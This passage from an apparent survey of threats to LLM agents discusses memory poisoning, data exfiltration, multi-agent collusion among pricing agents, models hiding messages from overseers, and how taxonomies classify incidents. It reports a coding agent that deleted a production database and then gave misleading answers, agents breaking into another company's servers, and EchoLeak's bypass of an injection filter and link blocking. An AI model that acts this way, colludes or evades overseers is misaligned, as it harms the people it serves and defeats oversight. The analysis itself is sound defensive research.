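where τₜ is the agent's experience and rₜ the feedback on it. In this formula θ covers the model's weights and also its prompts, memory, tools and workflow. Lin and colleagues exclude agents that merely add records to a memory, because no feedback steers those changes towards better performance. By this standard, the office assistant doesn't learn when it saves the supplier's note, but Hermes does learn when it revises a skill.

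Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes's self-improvement process. They report that all 40 persisted, but also that Hermes's security scanner blocked one of them. These results are hard to reconcile if they come from the same runs, but either way the scanner stopped almost none of these attacks. A saved payload also does no harm until the agent uses it, so the number that persisted doesn't measure harm.

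Some systems also change the weights. Lin and colleagues warn that hostile text in an agent's experience can end up in a model that trains on that experience. *RPMem* (2026) presents an agent memory that uses learned parameters to carry information about users across sessions. Planting a false preference in such a system would be poisoning in the strictest sense, even if the attacker only sent an email.

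### Inferring training data and leaking live data

In one of Torres and colleagues' attacks, an email asks the agent to copy an outside address on all of a client's correspondence. Pulipaka and colleagues imagine a saved memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular server. These attacks are exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. They reveal private information, as inversion does, but otherwise the two have little in common:

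| | Inversion | Exfiltration through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | In the training set | In files, messages and memory that the agent can open |
| What the attacker does | Queries the model and analyses its outputs | Gets the agent to send the data |
| What the attacker receives | An approximation | Usually an exact copy |
| How recent the data is | No later than the training | Current, and later documents too if the instruction stays in memory |
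| Main protection | Limits on what the model retains | Limits on what the agent can open and where it can send it |

Differential privacy shows why protection against one gives no protection against the other. A training method A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that no single training record has much influence on the model. The price list that the assistant opens on Thursday was never in D, so the assistant could email it to the supplier without violating the guarantee. This would be true even with ε = 0, when the model would have learned nothing from its training data.

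An attacker may be able to identify someone from an approximate portrait, but needs every character of an access token to use it. Language models can memorise exact strings, so a company should keep its credentials out of training data. But an attacker usually doesn't need to extract them, because the agent is already logged in. The supplier can get the assistant to make a payment without seeing a password. That makes the assistant a confused deputy and reveals no secret, although NIST lists its entry on connected resources under privacy.

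### Where the classic privacy attacks still matter

A company might fine-tune a model on its own contracts and emails so that its agents can use the information in them. File permissions can stop an employee from opening a contract, but they don't apply to whatever the model has memorised from it. Anyone who can query the model can try to extract a passage, or test whether a particular contract was in the training data. Deleting the contract wouldn't fix this, because the model would retain what it had memorised.

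Shared memory allows a similar attack without any training. In the systems that Dong and colleagues attacked, one user's question can retrieve records that came from another user's question. A user who can't read those records could still choose questions to test for a certain record, looking for answers that would be unlikely unless it existed. With a hospital's agent, this might reveal that a particular person is a patient. This is membership inference with the memory store in place of the training set. Unlike in the original attack, deleting the record would end the exposure, as long as the agent had made no copies.

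Attackers also have more reason to use inference when a company gets better at preventing exfiltration. If the assistant can't send the price list, a supplier may still work out a rival's price from the delivery days the assistant offers. That attack uses only the assistant's outputs, as inversion does, but the secret is in a live file. Neither "inversion" nor "exfiltration" describes it well, and a tester whose plan dropped the old privacy attacks would have no reason to look for it.

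### Stretching the words or dividing them

The term "poisoning" fits attacks on memory fairly well, because the attacker still corrupts something the system has stored, and the system misbehaves later without the attacker's help. Using "inversion" for any leak of private data would do more harm, because defenders would focus on the training process when they need to restrict an agent's access.

Even for poisoning, the single word hides differences that matter after an attack. Chu's timing classes already separate payloads in memory from payloads in weights. Skills need a place of their own, since an agent can build on them:

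| Where the payload is | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Current session | Until the session ends | End the session |
| Text memory | Until someone deletes it, though better matches may keep the agent from retrieving it | Delete the note and its copies |
| Skill | Through later revisions, which may build on it | Restore an older version and check what came after |
| Weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Restore an older model and lose what it has learned since |

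Lin and colleagues note that changes to text are reversible, unlike changes to the weights, which nobody can precisely undo. Reversing a change to text can still take some work, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may save a new note about what it did. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned text, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved copies of this kind, with or without the original. Deleting the original note would leave the copies. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, which would also help an investigator find the copies.

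Dividing attacks by location also shows where to put a defence. Torres and colleagues tested a filter that checks each note, including who supplied the information, before the agent saves it. The strictest version let through an average of 15% of the planted content with three of the four models, but 77% with the fourth, a small Llama model. They didn't test the filter against attackers who knew how it worked.

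Sorting attacks by location is difficult mainly because a payload can move. A false claim might begin in an email, become a note, shape a skill and finally enter the data used to train the next model. Investigators would need to record each location, because deleting the note does not change a model already trained on the claim.

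## Do harms among several agents reduce to harms by one?

The price list can leak even if the office assistant never opens it. Suppose the second agent, which searches the company's records, opens the list and puts some prices in its answer. The assistant then copies them into an email to the supplier. The company permits both actions. A monitor that stops the assistant from sending email after it reads the list would not block this one, because the assistant never read the list. The same monitor on the second agent would also miss the leak, because that agent sent no email.

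To put the question exactly, let Gᵢ be the set of runs that agent i's rules permit, and let H be the set of harmful combinations of runs. Is there a combination with

(τ₁, …, τₙ) ∈ H and τᵢ ∈ Gᵢ for every i?

The leak is such a combination, so the answer is yes. But it is also the old read-then-send problem split between two agents, and the old remedy works if the company treats both runs as one and keeps a single shared bit of memory. A group harm resists reduction in a stronger sense if no defender can see all the runs, or if the behaviour appears only in a particular combination of agents, so that testing each agent alone would miss it.

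### Four failures that look alike

Discussions of multi-agent risk often run together four things that differ in whether they need an attacker and in where a fault would show.

| What happens | Is there an attacker? | Does any single run show a fault? | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading injection: planted text makes an agent pass it on to others | Yes, at the start | Yes, in every agent that obeys it | Computer worm |
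| Cascade: agents act on a false signal from another agent | Not necessarily | Usually only in the first agent | Faulty node in a distributed system |
| False authority: an agent claims a rank or permission it lacks | Usually, though a model could make the claim without one | Yes, in the agent that makes the claim | Impersonation |
| Collusion: agents coordinate against those they serve or against outsiders | No outside attacker is needed | Sometimes not | Cartel |

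A spreading injection reduces most easily, because each new infection is an ordinary indirect prompt injection that arrives in another agent's message. What the single-agent view leaves out is the rate of spread. If each hijacked agent writes to k others, and a fraction p of them obey and pass the text on, each infection causes

R = k · p

new ones. With k = 20 and p = 10%, R is 2 and the number of new infections doubles every round. With p = 4%, R is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. A filter that still fails 4% of the time would be poor protection for one assistant but could stop a worm. Evidence from real deployments is thin. Chu lists a compromised sub-agent that takes over a whole network among three "production incidents", but describes what such an agent can do and gives no date or victim.

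A cascade can start without any agent making a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. If one bot charges 30% more than its rival and the other charges 1% less, each full round multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, an increase of about 29%. Either rule is harmless against a seller with a fixed price, so testing one bot against such a seller would not reveal the problem.

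False signals can also gain credibility through repetition. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings while hostile agents among them repeated one false claim, such as that a certain colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, though the schedules suffered less. When each hostile agent lied about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the lies but the schedules got worse. An honest error that several agents repeat could spread the same way.

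Microsoft classifies false claims of authority as inter-agent trust escalation. Nakamura and colleagues tested a mild version, in which two colluding agents posed as organisers so that others would leave them the best tasks. They measured the colluders' regret, the reward an agent misses by not choosing its best available action. Posing as an organiser lowered the colluders' average regret in five of nine combinations of model and communication network, and raised it in four. Sometimes both colluders went for the same task. With only five runs per combination, these results are weak evidence that claiming authority works, at least when the claim gives no access to anything.

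### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and how their designers want the group to behave, so the main categories don't depend on an attacker. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as competing sellers might.

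Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to any of these: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security. A spreading injection belongs under multi-agent security, and many cascades belong under network effects. They warn that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete.

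Miscoordination is the clearest example of harm without a faulty agent. In one experiment, a model trained on US driving conventions moved right for emergency vehicles, and a model trained on Indian conventions moved left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training. The training may account for part of the gap, but the argument doesn't depend on the numbers. The acceptable combinations are (left, left) and (right, right), and any pair of separate rules that permits both will also permit (left, right). The usual remedy is to impose one convention on everybody, which gives up one harmless combination to prevent the harmful ones.

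As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models prevented collapse in only 54% of runs. An agent that serves its user faithfully can contribute to such a collapse, so Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its user is not enough.

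### Pricing algorithms that learned high prices

Collusion can arise in three ways. It is instructed if someone tells the agents to coordinate, and incentivised if nobody tells them to but coordinating earns each agent more reward. It is emergent if they coordinate without being told to or rewarded for it.

The best-known experiment is of the incentivised kind. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program keeps a table Q(s, a), its estimate of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s, where s is the set of prices from the previous period. After each period, it updates one entry:

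new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the speed of learning, δ is the weight on future profit, and the maximum is over the prices a′ available in the next situation s′. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, weren't told to collude and couldn't communicate. Each experiment ran 1,000 sessions, and the programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

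Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by checking whether the programs punished price cuts, since high prices alone could also come from programs that learn badly. When they forced one program to cut its price for one period, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. On this evidence, the programs had learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

Six years later, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, turned learning off and examined what each program had learned. The study reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishment. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which doesn't fit punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point. The best available deviation would have raised a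 program's profit by 17.5% on average, so prices stayed high because the programs had never found it, rather than because they were deterred.

Their next test bears directly on reducibility. They took programs from different pairs and matched them with strangers, still without learning, and measured prices on the scale

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The score fell 80%, from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. In this market, that corresponds to a fall in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. If each program had been following its own collusive strategy, prices should have stayed high after the change of partner. Most of the effect depended on the particular pairing, so inspecting one program in isolation would have revealed little.

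Whether pricing programs collude with new partners depends on their design and on whether they can keep learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which programs that remembered only their own last price kept colluding with new partners. They also note that re-matched programs in the 2020 study coordinated again when they could keep learning, though it took tens of thousands of periods. These programs may differ from the ones firms use, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that their learning method is widespread in real pricing. Slow learning is a weaker objection now, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that, in a subset of runs, more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster.

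### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, read the notes it had left itself, and set a price. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, but nobody told them to avoid price wars or that their competitor was a computer. The collusion, if that is the right word, was therefore unprompted, although the instruction to maximise profit gave the agents an incentive for it.

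Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

To find out why, they rewound the runs and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. So fear of a price war can raise prices, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned one.

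Unlike the re-matching test, this experiment suggests that the tendency to charge high prices comes from an agent's model and instructions. The two agents had never trained together, and the researchers could raise an agent's price by editing its notes. A tester could therefore look for the tendency in one agent facing scripted rivals. But if only one seller behaves this way, customers are still safe because they can buy from the other.

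The tendency also varies between models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-focused wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other wording, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. The other two remedies, which changed the market rather than the agents, were stronger. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices under the profit-focused wording close to the competitive level, and adding a seller lowered them further.

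### Hidden messages and private channels

Pricing agents can coordinate through prices that everyone sees. Agents might also use a channel their overseers can't read. In a 2024 experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, Motwani and colleagues told one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could decode it and an equally capable overseer would notice nothing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and the older GPT-2 never. These models are long out of date. Because the models were told to collude, the experiment measured their ability to do so and doesn't show whether agents would collude uninvited.

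*Colosseum* comes closest to testing for emergent collusion. Nakamura and colleagues gave teams of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs, and opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members. The instructions didn't mention collusion and presented the channel like any other. With 19 models, the researchers compared these teams with identical ones that had no private channel. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the researchers measured the pair's actions by

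advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the pair

The rating rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but this gain was not reliable because the interval, −0.52 to 1.19, included zero. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce, and in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

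So a private channel changed agents' messages more than their actions. Some of the messages may also have been innocent. In a sample message from a team with no instruction to collude, one agent claims a task that suits it and asks its partner to avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a significant advantage in a longer test, but they had chosen it because its earlier result was high.

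When the researchers did instruct agents to do harm, the agents' success depended more on their roles than on their private channel. In a simulated hospital, colluding agents usually achieved their aims if the group included the agent in charge of supplies, while department agents often failed because they controlled too little. A company could therefore limit much of the damage through ordinary permissions, without knowing which agents might collude.

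### Worms, faulty nodes and cartels

People who doubt that groups of agents need new threat categories can point to existing ones in other fields. Network security, for example, has dealt with worms for decades. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) places attacks between agents under "protocol vulnerabilities", together with attacks on the connections between agents and tools. This category works well for forged messages, since a signature shows who sent a message, but a signature doesn't help when a genuine agent has been fooled and passes on a falsehood under its own name.

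Distributed computing has studied how groups can tolerate faulty members. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that a group of at least 3f + 1 members can reach agreement even if f of them send arbitrary false messages and no messages are signed. A system of ten agents could therefore tolerate three bad ones. But the guarantee is only useful if failures are independent enough to keep f small. Ten agents that run on the same model may all be misled by the same document, in which case f is ten. The theory still applies, but its usual remedy of adding more copies no longer helps.

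The cartel comparison is the hardest to extend. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without talking, but Calvano and colleagues observe that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) summarises a US Senate bill from January 2024 that would prohibit pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data. But the agents that Fish and colleagues tested used only their own results and prices that both sides could see. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so enforcers may still hold companies responsible for such agents.

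These fields therefore provide names for almost everything in the table, but their tests and remedies may not carry over to agents because they all relied on conditions that may no longer hold. Older security systems could usually distinguish messages from commands, designers of distributed systems could use differently built parts, and competition investigators could look for a conversation.

### The assistant and its second agent

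The harms involving the two agents in the office mostly reduce to harms by one agent. If the assistant passes on a hidden instruction from the supplier's email, the second agent has suffered an indirect prompt injection, though from an agent it is supposed to obey. A label recording that the text came from an outside email would expose the injection. If the second agent wrongly reports a late order and the assistant offers the supplier compensation, the combined run contains one mistake and its consequences. If the second agent falsely says that the employee has approved sending the prices, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, and the company can require approval to come directly from the employee.

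Collusion is a less obvious case. Suppose the company rewards both agents for finishing quickly. The second agent learns that the assistant never questions a short list of late orders, and the assistant learns that short lists mean less work. Neither has to lie or send a secret message, but customers left off the list hear nothing about their late orders. Replacing the second agent with one that searches thoroughly might end the habit, as re-matching did for the pricing programs. A fresh copy of the same model might not, if the habit is in the shared weights. Either way, the company can read both runs and count the missing orders, so it can treat the pair as one agent that is gaming its score.

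The company loses that option if the supplier also uses an agent. The company's assistant and the supplier's sales agent might settle into high prices because each gets credit for closing deals without a dispute. The company can't read the sales agent's notes or change its rewards, and its own assistant's run contains only polite, authorised emails. The two runs could be merged in principle, but nobody can do it in practice.

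### Evidence from deployed agents

Generative AI already sets some real prices. Fish and colleagues mention tools at Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. The closest thing to field evidence of collusion is older and concerns simpler software. Hammond and colleagues cite a study which found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two petrol stations after German stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. They think this strongly suggests collusion. The rise is consistent with collusion, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating high algorithmic prices with collusion, which requires several firms to sustain the prices jointly.

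The Hugging Face incident involved unwanted cooperation among hundreds of agents, which fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion. But many of those agents broke explicit rules in their own runs, so a good monitor watching each agent separately could have caught them.

A convincing case would start with a harm that a monitor detects when it reads all the agents' runs together, but misses when it reads each agent's separately, even with that agent's full history and instructions. Investigators would have to rule out an instruction to collude and common causes, such as a rise in wholesale costs or two firms using the same model. A regulator or platform could then run the re-matching test in real markets. In a random selection of many similar markets, it could replace one seller's agent with an equally capable one that has no history with its rival, and leave the other markets unchanged.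 If prices fell only where agents were replaced, then gradually rose again as the new pairs adapted to each other, the harm would depend on how the two agents interact. If prices stayed high whoever the partner was, testers could look for the cause in each agent separately.

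## How well the taxonomies sort real incidents

Researchers designed most of the attacks described so far to study one kind of failure, so it's no surprise that each fits a category. Real incidents are a harder test. A threat taxonomy should do four things with them:

- cover them, so that every incident gets at least one label;
- lead different people to the same label for the same incident;
- separate incidents that need different defences;
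- have a suitable category ready before a new kind of incident happens.

Finer categories give a company more guidance on what to fix, but they also leave more room for disagreement about how to classify an incident. A single category called "the agent did harm" would cover everything, and nobody would disagree about when to use it, but it wouldn't give that guidance.

### EchoLeak, Replit and Gemini's memory

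EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim Security discovered the flaw, which became public in June 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how an attacker could steal data by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. The email contained hidden instructions, worded to get past Microsoft's injection filter. When Copilot read them, it put confidential data into an image's web address, using a link format that its link-removal software missed. The user's software then fetched the image automatically. Copilot blocked requests to unknown websites, so the attacker routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

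Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak was therefore a demonstrated weakness in a real product rather than a known attack.

Replit sells a coding agent that writes and runs software. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a live production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Sotiropoulos mentions no attacker. The account is only a few lines long, which makes the incident hard to classify because the right label depends on the cause. If the agent had misread a real instruction, the deletion would look more like tool misuse.

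Google's Gemini can remember information between conversations. Sotiropoulos describes an attack in which someone gives Gemini text designed to make Gemini save it. The saved text alters facts and instructions that Gemini retrieves later, so Gemini can give wrong answers for weeks. MITRE documents a related demonstration in which an email contained instructions for Gemini to wait for the user's next request before searching for a private document. The delay bypassed a control on tools that run automatically.

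### Four incidents under five taxonomies

The table adds the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test. An asterisk marks a label assigned by one of the taxonomy's leaders. The other labels come from applying the published definitions, and another analyst might reasonably choose different ones.

| Taxonomy | EchoLeak | Gemini's memory | Replit | Hugging Face |
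|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity | None | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then data collection and exfiltration | Indirect prompt injection, then memory poisoning | None | Use of stolen credentials, lateral movement and exfiltration, if the agents count as the adversary |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent goal hijack* | Memory and context poisoning* | Rogue agents* | Rogue agents; identity and privilege abuse |
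| Microsoft, both versions | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection; memory poisoning | Excessive agency; hallucination | Excessive agency; insufficient isolation |
| Chu's layered model | Tool layer, T1 or T2 | Memory layer, T3 | Cognitive layer, timing unclear | Tool and coordination layers, timing unclear |

NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no label for the Replit incident because it excludes failures without an adversary. MITRE ATLAS has the same gap, since it defines all sixteen of its tactics by what "the adversary" is doing and the Replit incident had no adversary. The federal guidance on control incidents does describe agents that cross a limit on their own, but it doesn't divide those incidents into finer categories.

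The ATLAS labels for the Hugging Face incident depend on which company applies them, because Hugging Face can record an intruder while OpenAI has no adversary to record.

Giving an incident several labels isn't always a problem. MITRE's record of an attack on ChatGPT's memory, which is the model for the Gemini entry in the table, has seven steps. They include writing the prompt, hiding it in a shared document, and getting ChatGPT to read it and save false memories. Each step has its own technique label, so together the labels describe how the attack unfolded.

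OWASP's labels are more likely to overlap. Sotiropoulos files EchoLeak under goal hijack, but illustrates it with a variant in which Copilot emails a conversation and its attachments to the attacker. In the original attack, Copilot sent no email and may have answered the user's question. If it did, its final goal didn't change, and Microsoft's narrower definition of goal hijacking wouldn't apply.

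EchoLeak also fits three entries on OWASP's separate list for language-model applications: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. The 2026 version of the last entry covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's answer, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Improper output handling is probably the most useful label for someone fixing the flaw, because the leak would have failed if the software had not fetched the image, however the attacker worded the email. "Goal hijack" draws attention to the hostile instructions, which had already got past a filter designed to catch them.

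The categories also differ in how well they separate incidents that need different defences. The Replit and Hugging Face incidents both fall under OWASP's category for rogue agents. Replit needed a barrier between its agent and live data, whereas in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI needed better isolation, better monitoring and a test without impossible tasks. NIST gives EchoLeak and the Gemini attack the same name, although its categories for attackers' goals distinguish them. A company can stop EchoLeak by blocking outgoing requests, but after the Gemini attack it has to find and delete bad memories.

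Chu's layers sort that pair well, since one attack belongs to the tool layer and the other to the memory layer. The timing classes work less well for Replit. The harm followed quickly, which suggests T1 or T2, but nobody had planted anything, and that absence is a feature of T4, the slowest class. Chu's rule assigns doubtful cases to the faster class.

When Chu re-sorted five documented attacks, some defences moved, but this does not show that their new places are better. Testing that would require defending similar systems according to each scheme and comparing how many attacks succeeded.

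### Agreement between coders

Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders independently record and classify the attacks on agents in their 98 sources. When both coders recorded the same attack, they chose the same one of eight classes 78.6% of the time (κ = 0.75), which is good agreement. But they often disagreed about which attacks to record. One listed 280 and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. Both coders recorded the same attack and gave it the same class in about 125 cases, or 34% of the total. Some of the disagreement over what to record probably comes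 from one coder splitting an attack that the other counted once.

The coders agreed much less about which part of a system each safeguard acts on, giving the same answer for only 41% of safeguards (κ = 0.37). Sorting threats by component may therefore be unreliable, since it depends on people agreeing about where a defence belongs.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) tested OWASP's 2025 risk list for language-model applications. Two team members independently labelled 100 GitHub security advisories, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.76. An advisory could have several labels, and 37% did. The team had written a detailed guide to the categories, so people working only from OWASP's published list might agree less.

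Both studies used technical documents whose authors had usually already identified the weakness. News reports of agent failures are often vaguer. Neither study tested how consistently people sort incidents under the five taxonomies in the table, and published figures on this are hard to find. Agreement between coders can't be measured for the layered model because Chu coded it alone.

### OWASP's incident data

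OWASP's list for language-model applications has had a much larger test against reported incidents. It covers models used as components of software, while the agentic list covers models that act. For the edition released in August 2026, OWASP combined a vote by practitioners with incident data:

score = 0.75 · vote + 0.25 · incidents

with both measured on a common scale. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, give the details. They lead the list, though they present the analysis as their own work rather than OWASP's. Their collection contains 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had a usable label.

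Three language models sorted the records into 20 candidate categories, and a human reviewer checked 1,200 of them. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the answers, the reviewer still overruled the models on 553 records (46%). So on at least 350 or so records, the reviewer first disagreed and then accepted the models' label. The models may have been right in those cases, or their answers may have swayed the reviewer. There was no second reviewer to help tell which.

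The models' accuracy also varied widely by category. About 93% of the records they labelled as prompt injection belonged there, compared with 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, the searchable databases that many language-model applications use. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts statistically for such errors. Mistakes on single records can also cancel out when the categories are ranked by frequency. That ranking closely matched the one based on the reviewer's labels, with a correlation of 0.92.

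The incident ranking agreed only weakly with the practitioners' vote. The kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. This kappa compares two rankings of risks and says nothing about whether two people would label an incident alike. The largest disagreements were these:

| Risk | Place in the vote | Place in the incident data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
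| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through MCP tool connections | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to defenders' efforts. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Lambros and Wilson suggest that memory poisoning and attacks through tool connections are too new to have left many records. Both explanations are plausible, but together they make it hard to use any low count as evidence against the vote. Records of blocked attacks would help test OWASP's explanation, because if defences explain the low number of successful injections, companies should be seeing many failed ones.

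Excessive agency, giving a system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), an executive at the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. But the rise is weak evidence about incidents, because the vote supplied three-quarters of the score. Only about 29 people answered the survey behind the vote, although hundreds of experts contributed to the list. Lambros and Wilson also found that excessive agency, supply chain risks and poisoning were too close to rank reliably. They placed poisoning by the vote alone because they couldn't estimate how many poisoning incidents their data missed.

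The collection contains few incidents that clearly involve agents. As a check, Lambros and Wilson applied the same categories to 46 incidents that OWASP's agentic group had collected separately, and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. About 38% of the 1,200 records that the reviewer checked didn't belong in any category, often because they involved another kind of AI, such as facial recognition, but the classifier behind the ranking still assigned them to one. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their registry of agent incidents by marking records that fall outside the OWASP agentic list.

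### What the databases leave out

About 95% of the records that Lambros and Wilson labelled came from vulnerability databases, which help people find and repair software flaws. A GitHub advisory lists the affected package, its vulnerable versions, the severity and the type of coding weakness. Someone reporting the Replit deletion this way would have little to enter, because the account of it describes no coding flaw that an attacker could exploit and no software version that fixes one. Incidents like this can be common without appearing in such a database.

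These databases can also obscure the model's part in the incidents they do cover. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness in 295 advisories that mentioned language models. Most involved familiar problems, such as programs that run commands supplied by an attacker. This supports the view that old categories still work, but only for flaws in code, which is what the advisories' standard labels describe. One advisory correctly labeled a flaw in a language-model package as code injection, but the label did not show that an attacker could exploit the flaw through prompt templates.

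EchoLeak did get a database entry, because it had an identifiable flaw, a possible attacker and a fix. Even so, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records different official severity scores for it, 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database.

Incidents without an attacker are more likely to appear in databases based on news reports, which supplied only 342 of the records that Lambros and Wilson labelled. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no measurement of how many such incidents their method missed, so they assumed it found about 1% of them. The estimates for these harms depend heavily on that assumption, under which a single record can stand for dozens of others.

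News databases miss a lot too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. One had 16 and the other had 20, with only six in common. If the databases had found incidents independently, a standard estimate of the total would be

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

while together they list 30. The true total is probably higher, because both rely on public reports and are likely to miss the same unreported cases. A false memory that quietly changes an assistant's answers weeks later may never become news, since the user might not notice it.

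Databases also define "incident" differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions include harm that could have happened but didn't. EchoLeak would count only under those broader definitions. Changing the definition could therefore change how important prompt injection appears, even if attackers use it just as often.

### Categories that came before the incident

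A category written with a past incident in mind will naturally fit that incident. Sotiropoulos used EchoLeak, Replit and the Gemini attack as examples a month after OWASP released its agentic list, so their good fit with the list is no evidence of foresight.

NIST and Microsoft have a better claim to have anticipated EchoLeak. Both had published taxonomies with a category for indirect prompt injection before the flaw became public, and NIST's mentioned leaks through image addresses. But the idea wasn't new by then. MITRE describes an earlier attack on Slack's AI assistant in which the attacker hid a secret key in a link and tricked the victim into clicking it, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

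When Microsoft announced version 2, it said its year of tests had "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures that nobody on the team had expected. The announcement doesn't name a prediction that failed, so outsiders can't judge how serious the errors were. The clearest omission was attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, which had "no meaningful precedent" in version 1. At least one addition was not a missed prediction, since the entry on MCP and plugins expanded an existing one after the technology had become standard. The same red team wrote the taxonomy and ran the tests, which may have biased it toward finding failures already on its list.

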